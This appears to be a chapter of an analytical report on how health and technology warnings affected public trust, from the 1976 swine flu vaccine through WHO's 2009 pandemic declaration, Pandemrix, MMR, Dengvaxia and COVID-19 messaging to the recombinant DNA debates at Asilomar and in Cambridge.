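The pandemic's failure to arrive does not prove that the decision was bad. A rough calculation shows how likely a pandemic had to be for vaccination to save more lives than it cost. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. If one that size had struck the 213 million people of 1976, each person's chance of dying would have been about 1 in 3,550. A vaccine that was 70% effective, in the middle of the range Neustadt and Fineberg give, would have lowered that chance by about 1 in 5,070. With *p* as the probability of the pandemic, the vaccine breaks even when

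*p* × (1 / 5,070) = 1 / 2,000,000

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0025, or about 1 in 400. An adviser who privately thought 2% was eight times above that line. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone was a better bet than doing nothing.

As Alexander's question suggested, the government could instead have made the vaccine, stored it, and used it only if swine flu reappeared. Compared with that plan, vaccinating people early saves only those who would have died because of the delay. If a stockpile could have saved three quarters of the lives, the break-even probability is four times as high, at 1%. By October the world had gone eight months without another outbreak, including the Southern Hemisphere's winter, so the true probability may well have been below 1%. Paralysis, cost and the risk to the CDC's reputation raise the threshold further. Officials could not have known the exact risk of Guillain-Barré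 syndrome, but they could have allowed for unknown side effects.

Ordering the vaccine in March was therefore a good decision, but promising then to vaccinate everyone that autumn, with no agreed point at which to reconsider, was a mistake and would have been one even if a pandemic had come.

The CDC's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and in that time air travellers could carry the virus across the country. Edwin Kilbourne, the adviser most convinced that a pandemic was coming, defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar also argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. But sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. If they were right, waiting would still have saved most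 of the people the vaccine could save in a pandemic, though not all.

### What WHO meant by a pandemic

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, called swine flu, spread from Mexico. By 11 June laboratories had confirmed cases in 74 countries, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Its official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a disease had spread. According to *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, WHO thought at the time that the illness was about as severe as seasonal flu, except that it seemed to hit healthy young people harder.

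The word "pandemic" suggested something worse, and WHO was partly responsible. A document on its website had said that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then changed such documents to match the official definition, without notice or explanation, and critics concluded that it had made a pandemic easier to declare. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Council of Europe by a British member of parliament, cited experts who thought WHO could declare a pandemic so early only because it had dropped severity from its criteria in May.

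The definition also had financial consequences, because several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. They had planned for bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. A declaration based on spread therefore triggered purchases meant for a very deadly disease, even though this one was mostly mild. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans" rather than a conspiracy.

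The German politician Wolfgang Wodarg spoke of a "false pandemic" and accused drug companies of helping to bring it about, according to PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"*. WHO made the charge hard to answer by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010. Five of them and one outside adviser to the group had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

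### The Council of Europe and the review committee

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, criticised wasted money, "unjustified fears" and secrecy. The Assembly said WHO had "vastly overestimated" the pandemic's seriousness. It also feared that people would ignore health authorities in the next pandemic, which might be far worse.

An independent committee replied the following year in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the critical study of the 1976 alarm. The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, and noted that WHO had delayed the declaration until the spread was undeniable. But it agreed with much of the criticism of WHO's conduct. It found that WHO had kept information about its advisers secret to shield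 them from pressure, but that this had fed suspicion. It also found that WHO had been too reluctant to admit its part in the confusion over the definition of a pandemic.

The committee insisted that critics should judge WHO's assessment of severity by what it could have known at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Those figures were frightening, but they covered only hospital patients, so no one could tell from them how dangerous a typical infection was. In August 2009, American presidential advisers described a possible 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The actual toll was about a fifth of the midpoint of that range. However, most of the dead were under 65, and children were about seven times as likely to die as in an ordinary flu season.

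The committee makes the stronger case about WHO's motives, and the Assembly about WHO's openness. WHO had not claimed that the virus was especially deadly, but its main failure was letting people continue to think so. It made this worse by stopping its regular press conferences after the declaration.

### France orders 94 million doses

France ordered 94 million doses, enough to give about three quarters of its population two doses each. Only about 8% of people, roughly five million, got the vaccine. Part of the surplus arose because regulators found that one dose was enough for most people. The government cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010.

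Most French people had made up their minds about the vaccine before anyone could be sure the alarm was exaggerated. In *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population*, Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues (2010) surveyed 2,253 adults in November 2009, while the virus was still spreading, and found that only 17% had accepted the vaccine or intended to. According to *Influenza vaccination coverage against seasonal and pandemic influenza and their determinants*, only a third of the public then considered the illness severe, and some also doubted a vaccine that regulators had approved through a fast-track procedure.

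The government had also left out family doctors, who normally give most flu injections and were best placed to answer those doubts. It vaccinated people in special centres instead. *Pandemic Influenza (A/H1N1) Vaccine Uptake among French Private General Practitioners* gives the practical reasons, which included multi-dose vials and a fear that doctors would be overwhelmed with patients. Many doctors felt excluded, as they had in an earlier dispute over hepatitis B vaccine.

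### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

Sweden and Finland recommended vaccination to everyone, and about 60% of Swedes and half of Finns agreed. Both countries used GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine Pandemrix. In August 2010 doctors there reported an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden, uncontrollable sleepiness. A Finnish study, *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, found that vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 were 12.7 times as likely to develop narcolepsy within about eight months. That amounted to one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated.

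In Sweden the state has accepted that Pandemrix caused about 440 cases, according to *A Dialogue about Vaccine Side Effects*. Swedish authorities estimate that mass vaccination saved about 60 lives. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how one weighs a lifelong illness against a death. Suppose four cases of narcolepsy are as bad as one death. The harm then equals 110 deaths, and the programme did more harm than good. But if the virus had been five times as deadly, roughly as the American scenario implied, vaccination might have saved 300 lives. With *p* as the probability of that worse pandemic, the programme breaks even when

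60 × (1 − *p*) + 300 × *p* = 110

which gives *p* ≈ 0.21. A government that knew about the narcolepsy would have needed to think the worse pandemic at least 21% likely. If ten cases are as bad as one death, vaccination was worthwhile even in the mild pandemic that occurred.

Nobody knew in 2009 that Pandemrix carried a risk of narcolepsy, and it was reasonable that summer to think a worse pandemic fairly likely. Although the Swedish programme turned out badly, it therefore looks more defensible than the American one of 1976. A narrower programme would still have limited the harm. Britain offered Pandemrix first to people at high risk and then to children under five, so most healthy schoolchildren never received it.

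### Did the alarms have lasting effects?

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the 1976 programme had traumatised the officials involved but had little effect on the general public, though they admitted that nobody had good information. They predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying "wolf" when it next proposed something new. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* mentions "sustained" consequences for people's willingness to seek vaccines, but only as the view of some critics. Later behaviour doesn't suggest a large effect. The share of Americans over 65 having an annual flu injection roughly doubled between 1989 and 1997, to more than 60%. When the government again offered a swine flu vaccine in 2009, about 80 million Americans received it, which was about a quarter of the population and three times the French share.

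France provides the best evidence of lasting harm. In the French health agency's surveys, about 90% of people favoured vaccination in general in 2005, but only about 60% did in 2010. Support had recovered to about 75% by 2016. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* found that seasonal flu vaccine uptake among people at risk rose modestly in most groups during the pandemic, but the rise reversed the next winter and uptake then changed little. It suggests that the controversy over the 2009 campaign may be part of the explanation.

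But the survey figures cannot separate the effect of the false alarm from that of other things that angered people about the campaign, such as its cost, the secrecy over purchases and some advisers' ties to industry. France also had older doubts about vaccines. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* reports that in 1998 the health minister stopped hepatitis B vaccination in schools while scientists investigated a possible link with multiple sclerosis. They found no link, but the schools programme never resumed and public concern persisted.

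Broken expectations alone do not determine trust, or Sweden and Finland would have lost more of it than France. Most people in both countries took Pandemrix, as officials asked, and hundreds of children became permanently ill as a result. Fewer elderly Finns took the seasonal flu vaccine for several years afterwards. Yet *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* reports vaccination rates above 97% in the Nordic countries and great public trust in the Swedish programme. Swedes and Finns already had high trust in their institutions before 2009, which probably explains both why so many accepted Pandemrix and why confidence survived it. Sweden also acknowledged the injuries and paid compensation, which may have helped, but nobody has isolated that effect.

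The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test for all three countries. In December 2020 only about 40% of French people told pollsters they would get vaccinated, but by early 2022 roughly nine in ten adults in France had received at least one dose, about the same share as in Sweden and Finland. France reached that level after the government barred people without a health pass from cafés and long-distance trains, while the Nordic countries relied much less on such pressure. French hesitancy may have made compulsion necessary, and people who get vaccinated because of a rule have not necessarily regained their trust.

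The evidence that a false alarm made anyone refuse a COVID-19 vaccine is weak, because no one seems to have followed the same people from 2009 to 2020. The comparison between countries suggests that earlier levels of trust mattered more.

The 2009 alarm may have had a clearer effect on the people who issue warnings. WHO did not declare the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an international emergency until August 2014, months after it had begun. Several critics of the delay thought WHO was afraid of again being accused of exaggeration.

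## Vaccine scares and assurances: MMR, dengue and COVID-19

Disputes over three other vaccines are easier to interpret than the swine flu campaigns, because each began with a single error of a different kind. In Britain, a researcher exaggerated a risk of the MMR vaccine, which officials rightly called safe. In the Philippines, the government dismissed a danger from a dengue vaccine, and the danger turned out to be real. In the United States, officials in 2021 promised more protection against infection from COVID-19 vaccines than the evidence supported.

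### Wakefield's twelve children

Britain introduced a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) in 1988. In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and twelve colleagues. It described twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents or doctors of eight had linked the start of the symptoms to MMR. The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved a connection, and a study of this kind could not have done so. About nine in ten British toddlers had the vaccine, at roughly the age when parents first notice autism, so many autistic children would by coincidence have been vaccinated shortly before their parents noticed the signs.

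At a press conference to launch the paper, Wakefield nevertheless urged parents to choose separate vaccines against the three diseases. This oversold the risk, and the paper contained no evidence that separate vaccines would be safer. He also had not told readers that he was working for a solicitor who was preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers. The journalist Brian Deer revealed this in 2004, and ten of the co-authors then withdrew the paper's interpretation. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Deer later compared the paper with the children's medical records and found that Wakefield had misreported their histories.

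In England, 92% of children had received MMR by their second birthday in 1995–96, and 91% in 1997–98. Coverage fell to 80% in 2003–04, with about 70% in London, and did not return to 92% until 2012–13. One dose fails to protect about 5% of children, so the share of two-year-olds without protection roughly doubled, from 13% to 24% at the lowest point.

Measles came back slowly. In 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles in 14 years, and by 2008 the virus was spreading continuously again. The worst outbreak centred on Swansea, in south Wales, where about 1,200 people had suspected measles between November 2012 and July 2013 and one man died. Many of the patients were older children and teenagers who had missed the vaccine during the scare.

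In 1997, before Wakefield's paper came out, Swansea's evening newspaper campaigned on behalf of parents who believed MMR had harmed their children. Two public health researchers, Brendan Mason and Peter Donnelly, found that uptake then fell by about 14% where the newspaper circulated and by about 2% in the rest of Wales. All of Wales had the same government and had been through the same BSE crisis, so the campaign probably caused much of the difference.

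### Did mad cow disease make the MMR scare worse?

Health officials replied that MMR was safe, and large studies supported them. One, published in 2002, covered more than 500,000 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among those who were vaccinated. But the government had admitted only two years before Wakefield's paper that BSE had probably killed people, and some parents cited BSE when explaining to researchers why official reassurance did not convince them. In December 2001 Tony Blair, citing privacy, refused to say whether his baby son had had MMR, and newspapers treated his refusal as a sign of doubt.

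Two comparisons suggest that distrust left over from BSE was a minor cause. Uptake of the other vaccines that the same officials recommended for toddlers stayed at around 94% throughout the scare, and most parents readily accepted a new meningitis vaccine in 1999. A general loss of faith in government health advice should have reduced uptake of these vaccines too. Britain also had a worse vaccine scare in the 1970s, before BSE existed, when some doctors claimed that the whooping cough vaccine caused brain damage and uptake fell from about 80% to about 30%.

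News coverage may have mattered more. In a 2002 survey by researchers at Cardiff University, about half the respondents thought the evidence for and against a link between MMR and autism was evenly balanced. Many reports had given that impression by quoting one person on each side, although nearly all the evidence was against a link.

MMR uptake recovered after the scare, which shows that an oversold risk need not permanently damage a safety measure. Uptake began to rise the year after Deer's first report and eventually passed its old level. It has since slipped to about 89%, and England had more than 2,900 confirmed measles cases in 2024, the most since 2012. Difficulty getting appointments is one reason for this second decline, so the decline is weak evidence that the scare had a lasting effect. Some people still believe Wakefield's claim, however. *The Case for Assessing the Drivers of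 Measles Vaccine Uptake* cites an Australian study in which belief that vaccines cause autism rose from 8.7% in 2017 to 14.4% in 2023, long after the retraction.

### Warnings about a dengue vaccine

Four viruses cause dengue, and a second infection with a different one is much more likely to be fatal than the first. One explanation is that antibodies from the first infection stick to the new virus without disabling it and help it enter the immune cells where it multiplies. A vaccine that acts like a first infection could therefore protect children who have already had dengue but endanger those who have not.

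In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren aged nine and over. Scientific American's *How the World's First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster* describes the warnings the department had received. In trials by the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, vaccinated Asian children aged two to five were seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be hospitalised with dengue in the third year. In March 2016 two Manila epidemiologists, Antonio and Leonila Dans, and other doctors warned the health secretary, Janette Garin, in a letter that the vaccine could be risky for some children. ABS-CBN's *US-based expert forewarned govt on Dengvaxia, but DOH ignored him* reports that Scott Halstead, an American dengue specialist, warned in the journal *Vaccine* that same month against giving it to people who had never had dengue.

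Sanofi could not easily settle the question because it had taken blood from only a small share of the trial children before vaccinating them, so nobody knew which of the others had already had dengue. Advisers to WHO called the danger a "theoretical possibility" and recommended the vaccine for children aged nine and over in places where dengue was very common. Most children there would already have been infected by that age. Antonio Dans later said that in the government's place he would have believed WHO too.

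Garin therefore had good support for recommending the vaccine. But the theoretical risk remained, and Dengvaxia entered the national programme within months of being licensed, when new vaccines usually took three to five years. When the Danses kept speaking to the press, Garin warned that doctors who spread "misinformation" about Dengvaxia would be responsible for every dengue death it could have prevented. According to Dyer (2017), in *Philippines halts dengue immunisation campaign owing to safety risk*, WHO itself cautioned in July 2016 that the vaccine might threaten people with no previous infection, but the campaign continued unchanged.

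Sanofi then used a new test to work out which trial children had caught dengue before vaccination. On 29 November 2017 it announced that people who had never been infected should not get the vaccine. The government suspended the programme in December, after more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

In *Ethics of a partially effective dengue vaccine*, Halstead, Katzelnick and colleagues (2020) estimated what would happen to about 880,000 vaccinated children over four years and what would have happened to them without the vaccine.

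| Estimated cases of severe dengue | With the vaccine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Children never infected before vaccination | 480 | 75 |
| Children infected once before | 597 | 3,472 |
| Total | 1,077 | 3,547 |

On these figures, the programme prevented about 2,500 severe cases overall but caused about 400 among the 132,000 children who had never had dengue, or roughly one in 330. The estimate of 400 is uncertain because it is based on twelve severe cases among vaccinated children in the trials and one among unvaccinated children. A similar pattern in younger children makes it less likely that the difference was due to chance.

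The estimate also implies that most severe dengue in vaccinated children would have happened even without the vaccine. Parents could not tell which cases those were. By September 2018 the health department had counted 154 deaths from all illnesses among vaccinated children, 19 of them from confirmed dengue.

### Confidence and measles in the Philippines

*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared a 2015 survey with a 2018 survey of 1,500 people. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%. The share who agreed at all fell much less, from 99.5% to 76% on importance and from 97% to 65% on safety, because many people still agreed but less strongly. Hartigan-Go, a co-author, was a former health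 official whom prosecutors later charged over the dengue vaccination programme, but the drop is too large for his involvement to explain.

This is better evidence of spreading distrust than BSE or fluoridation provides, because researchers had asked the same questions about vaccines in general before the scare. The surveys still cannot isolate the effect of the broken assurance, because a new president had taken office since the programme began and his officials used the affair against their predecessors. Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery*, interviewed 19 people who worked on vaccination policy and found that many blamed what one called a "political circus". The Public Attorney's Office held a televised autopsy of a child, and a blogger's accusation of "genocide" spread on Facebook. Health department doctors often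 could not reply because they were under investigation.

According to LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, other countries that had licensed Dengvaxia changed their guidance and avoided comparable turmoil. Brazil's state of Paraná also had a public programme. The company's announcement therefore had different effects in different countries, although only the Philippines had given the vaccine to so many schoolchildren.

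Measles vaccination fell as well. Dyer (2019), in *Philippines measles outbreak is deadliest yet as vaccine scepticism spurs disease comeback*, gives coverage of 88% in 2014, 73% in 2017 and about 55% in 2018. Sanofi made its announcement only in the last weeks of 2017, so more than half of the fall seems to have followed the scare, but a substantial part came before it. *Mapping routine measles vaccination in low- and middle-income countries* estimates a smaller decline, from 80% in 2017 to 69% in 2018. It also notes that the country ran out of measles vaccine in 2018, so parents who wanted the vaccine could not always get it.

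Francisco Duque, then health secretary, said in *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* that the measles outbreak of 2018 and 2019 killed more than 500 children. He thought hesitancy had further reduced vaccination coverage that was already low. The record supports him, because the Philippines also had a nationwide measles resurgence in 2013 and 2014, which *Progress Toward Measles Elimination* attributes partly to low coverage since 1998. The Dengvaxia scare probably made the later outbreak larger, but the conditions for one already existed.

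*Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* found that confidence had started to recover by 2019 but had not reached its 2015 level. The prosecutions have lasted longer than the programme. In 2024 a court dismissed the first eight criminal cases because the prosecution's witnesses had offered "non-expert opinion" (Manila Bulletin, *Garin's dengvaxia charges junked as prosecution's 'non-expert' witnesses sink case*, 2024). In January 2025 the justice secretary ordered prosecutors to withdraw 98 homicide cases against Garin and two others (Inquirer, *DOJ drops Dengvaxia cases vs Garin, 2 others*, 2025). But another 35 cases continued, and in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss them (The Manila Times, *Dengvaxia trial looms after judge junks motions to dismiss case*, 2026). The accused include executives of Sanofi, which had disclosed the risk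 itself, so other manufacturers may conclude that it is dangerous to give a late warning.

### Masks and vaccines in the United States

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them. Scientists did not know how well masks worked outside hospitals, but Adams dismissed the benefit rather than calling it unproven, and many people noticed that his two reasons were hard to reconcile. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone, citing new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. That evidence justified a change of advice, but officials could have explained the change more easily if they had called the first advice provisional and admitted that they were trying to save masks for hospitals.

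The first results from COVID-19 vaccine trials came out in late 2020. In Pfizer's trial, eight vaccinated people and 162 people in a placebo group of about the same size developed symptomatic COVID-19, an effectiveness of 95%. Researchers had followed most participants for only about two months after the second dose. They did not routinely test people who felt well, so the trial could not show how often vaccinated people caught the virus without symptoms or passed it on.

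On 29 March 2021, the CDC published better evidence from a study of nearly 4,000 health and other essential workers who took weekly tests. Full vaccination prevented about 90% of infections. That day the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". Her agency corrected her within days. President Joe Biden made a stronger claim in July, telling a town hall audience, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations."

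Neither claim was true even on the most favourable data. If 5% of the roughly 160 million Americans then fully vaccinated would have caught the virus over a few months without the vaccine, 90% protection would still have left 800,000 of them infected. By the time Biden spoke, protection was weakening and the more infectious Delta variant was spreading. An outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, that month infected 469 state residents, three quarters of them fully vaccinated. On 27 July the CDC told vaccinated people in areas with many cases to wear masks indoors again, ten weeks after telling them they could stop.

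The Delta variant, which officials could not have predicted precisely, explains part of the disappointment. Officials are responsible for the part that came from presenting 90% protection as 100%. The more important promise, protection against death, held up well. In the autumn of 2021, unvaccinated adults were still dying of COVID-19 at more than ten times the rate of vaccinated adults.

### Trust by party

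Polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, show that Republicans lost much of their trust in the CDC before officials had a COVID-19 vaccine to make promises about. In April 2020, 90% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats trusted the agency's information on the coronavirus. By September, only 60% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Both groups had heard the CDC reverse its advice on masks, but President Donald Trump had also repeatedly contradicted the agency over the summer, and there were reports that his appointees had interfered with its publications.

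The next large change came after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of vaccines and fluoride, became health secretary in 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In November the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. Early in 2026 it announced a cut in recommended childhood immunisations from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*.

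Trust fell again, this time mostly outside the Republican Party. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50% of adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year before. Trust rose only among Republicans, from 63% to 67%, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (2026). KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) found that in July 56% of adults had little or no confidence in federal agencies to recommend childhood vaccine schedules.

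State and local agencies have kept more trust, at 66% and 70% in the Harvard poll. Pierson argues that people cannot easily switch to a better public institution, but this applies less here because a federal country has other health departments, and some states are now acting as alternatives. Trump signed an order in August calling for fewer childhood vaccine recommendations, but in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expects little immediate effect because courts have blocked similar changes and states increasingly set policy without following federal advice.

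### Overpromising or partisanship?

In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that officials and scientists damaged their own credibility by concealing uncertainty and discouraging dissent. Some survey evidence supports this. When Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues polled Americans in early 2022, those with little trust in health agencies often complained of inconsistent recommendations and political influence. In the experiments with imaginary vaccines, speakers who had made confident claims also lost more trust when bad news followed than speakers who had made careful ones, though the difference was modest.

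About 70% of Americans completed the first course of a COVID-19 vaccine, but only about 17% took the updated booster offered from September 2022. The drop is hard to interpret. Some people who skipped the booster may have felt misled about the first doses, while others had already had the disease and no longer feared it.

In *The Deadly Rise of Anti-Science* (2023), the paediatrician and vaccine scientist Peter Hotez instead blames an organised movement, allied with politicians and broadcasters on the American right, for persuading people to refuse vaccines. Misinformation can have this effect. In an experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021), seeing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the share of people who would definitely accept one by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States.

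Falsehoods were only part of the problem. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated that Facebook stories that raised doubts about vaccines, but which fact-checkers had not flagged, reduced willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did, because far more people saw them. In a typical example, a mainstream newspaper accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his injection. As with the Pittsburgh deaths in 1976, telling people beforehand how many deaths to expect by coincidence after vaccination would have helped.

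The timing suggests that partisanship was the main cause of the split between the parties. Republican trust fell steeply in 2020, before the promises of 2021. Democrats were more likely to have believed those promises and acted on them, yet they turned against the CDC only when Kennedy took over, not when the promises failed. But partisanship cannot easily explain why only 67% of Republicans trusted the CDC under their own administration, compared with 90% in April 2020. The two polls asked different questions, and Kennedy's attacks on the agency would discourage trust in it. Still, the pandemic may have had a lasting effect, and overpromising may have contributed to it by confirming what sceptics already suspected.

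### Childhood vaccines and measles

The Harvard researchers found that the share of Americans calling childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, which suggests that distrust of COVID-19 vaccines had not simply spread to other vaccines by then. The share fell to 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026, still slightly above its 2019 level.

Support for requiring vaccination changed sooner. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted schools to require MMR fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while support among Democrats hardly changed. Yet 88% of all Americans thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks in both years. The dispute over COVID-19 mandates seems to have weakened acceptance of vaccine requirements more than belief in the vaccines themselves.

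MMR coverage among children starting school fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, and exemptions from vaccine requirements rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. The increase in exemptions can account for less than half of the fall. The rest is partly due to missed appointments during the pandemic and parents who never handed in the paperwork.

Even a small national decline matters when unvaccinated families live close together. The large measles outbreak in west Texas began in January 2025 in a religious community where many parents had refused vaccines before COVID-19. By 24 November 2026 the United States had recorded 6,039 measles cases and nine deaths that year, compared with 2,289 cases in all of 2025, according to Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*. A week earlier, the Pan American Health Organization had withdrawn the measles elimination status that the country had held since 2000.

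Most Americans still accept the MMR vaccine. KFF (2026) found in October that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines was high in both parties, but about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out was healthier. Trump's August order would encourage this belief, since it calls for splitting MMR into three separate injections, as Wakefield recommended in 1998. The British government refused to split the vaccine because children would wait longer for protection and some would never finish the course. American parents who wanted separate injections would need to find a supplier, because the manufacturer stopped selling them in the United States in 2009.

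## Early warnings that did not destroy trust: recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and the year 2000 bug

Most of the earlier cases are well known because people lost trust. Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and the year 2000 computer bug also drew prominent early warnings, but little of the feared harm happened, and none led to a lasting backlash comparable to Europe's rejection of GM crops.

### A voluntary pause

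Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, fearing that this might spread cancer. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that step.

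By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to put antibiotic resistance genes into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all observed the pause. Berg's group avoided overselling the risk by describing the dangers as possible and asking for time to assess them.

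### The Asilomar meeting

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed to resume most experiments under restrictions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that "ignorance" compelled caution. It said that the rules should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved, and that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than suspected.

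The scientists matched four levels of precaution to four levels of estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered on leaving. A few experiments, such as those with toxin genes, were too dangerous to do with existing equipment. The participants also planned to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Federal guidelines later required that no more than one in 100 million of these bacteria survive there.

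Four or five people voted against the final statement. They included James Watson, who had helped write the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of the panel that had proposed the strictest rules had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted they had little such experience. Anderson had also brought evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria, but the meeting moved too fast to consider this properly. The scientists may therefore have rated the risk somewhat higher than the available evidence justified, though they said plainly that they were guessing.

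Other critics objected to who attended and what they discussed. Berg chose the participants himself. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed it. The organisers kept to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned that the public, which paid for the research, would insist on a say. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to stick together and finish the job themselves.

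### Cambridge sets its own rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. On the evening the NIH announced them, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Time's *Doomsday* quotes his fear that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and for a citizens' review board, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported.

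The board's eight members included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse and a doctor. They met twice a week that autumn, questioned Harvard and MIT scientists, and held public debates. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules that the council would accept. The universities therefore had to persuade people who could stop the research.

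In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. Experiments at the second-highest level of physical containment, for example, would always have to use the weakened bacteria. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reported praise from both sides. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had shown "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, had only one reservation, that the precautions would have been enough for still more dangerous experiments.

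The council passed an ordinance in February. Laboratory technicians gained seats on the universities' safety committees, and a permanent citizens' committee took over supervision. Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, reported that its members asked the original board how to do the job. Cambridge later became a major centre of biotechnology, nicknamed "Genetown". Its universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the city's rules evidently did not drive them away.

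Historians disagree about whether the scientists or the public deserve the credit. The National Library of Medicine says the scientists' caution did much to calm the public. It also says that none of the legal controls proposed at the time became law, which overlooks the Cambridge ordinance. Issues in Science and Technology calls the scientists' self-policing a small part of a larger process. The sequence of events supports this view, since the conflict in Cambridge came to a head sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting and eased once residents had set their own conditions.

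### Loosening the rules

Around the beginning of 1978, Berg called his group's earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted" in *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*. More than 250 studies had caused no known harm. This was weak evidence about rare disasters, because 250 safe studies are compatible with a risk of up to about 1.2% per study. The stronger evidence was that specialists in infectious disease now agreed that *E. coli* K-12 could not colonise a healthy gut, and that adding a bit of foreign DNA would not make it infectious. Berg had a motive to play down the danger, since he was arguing against a bill in Congress, but nothing since has proved him wrong.

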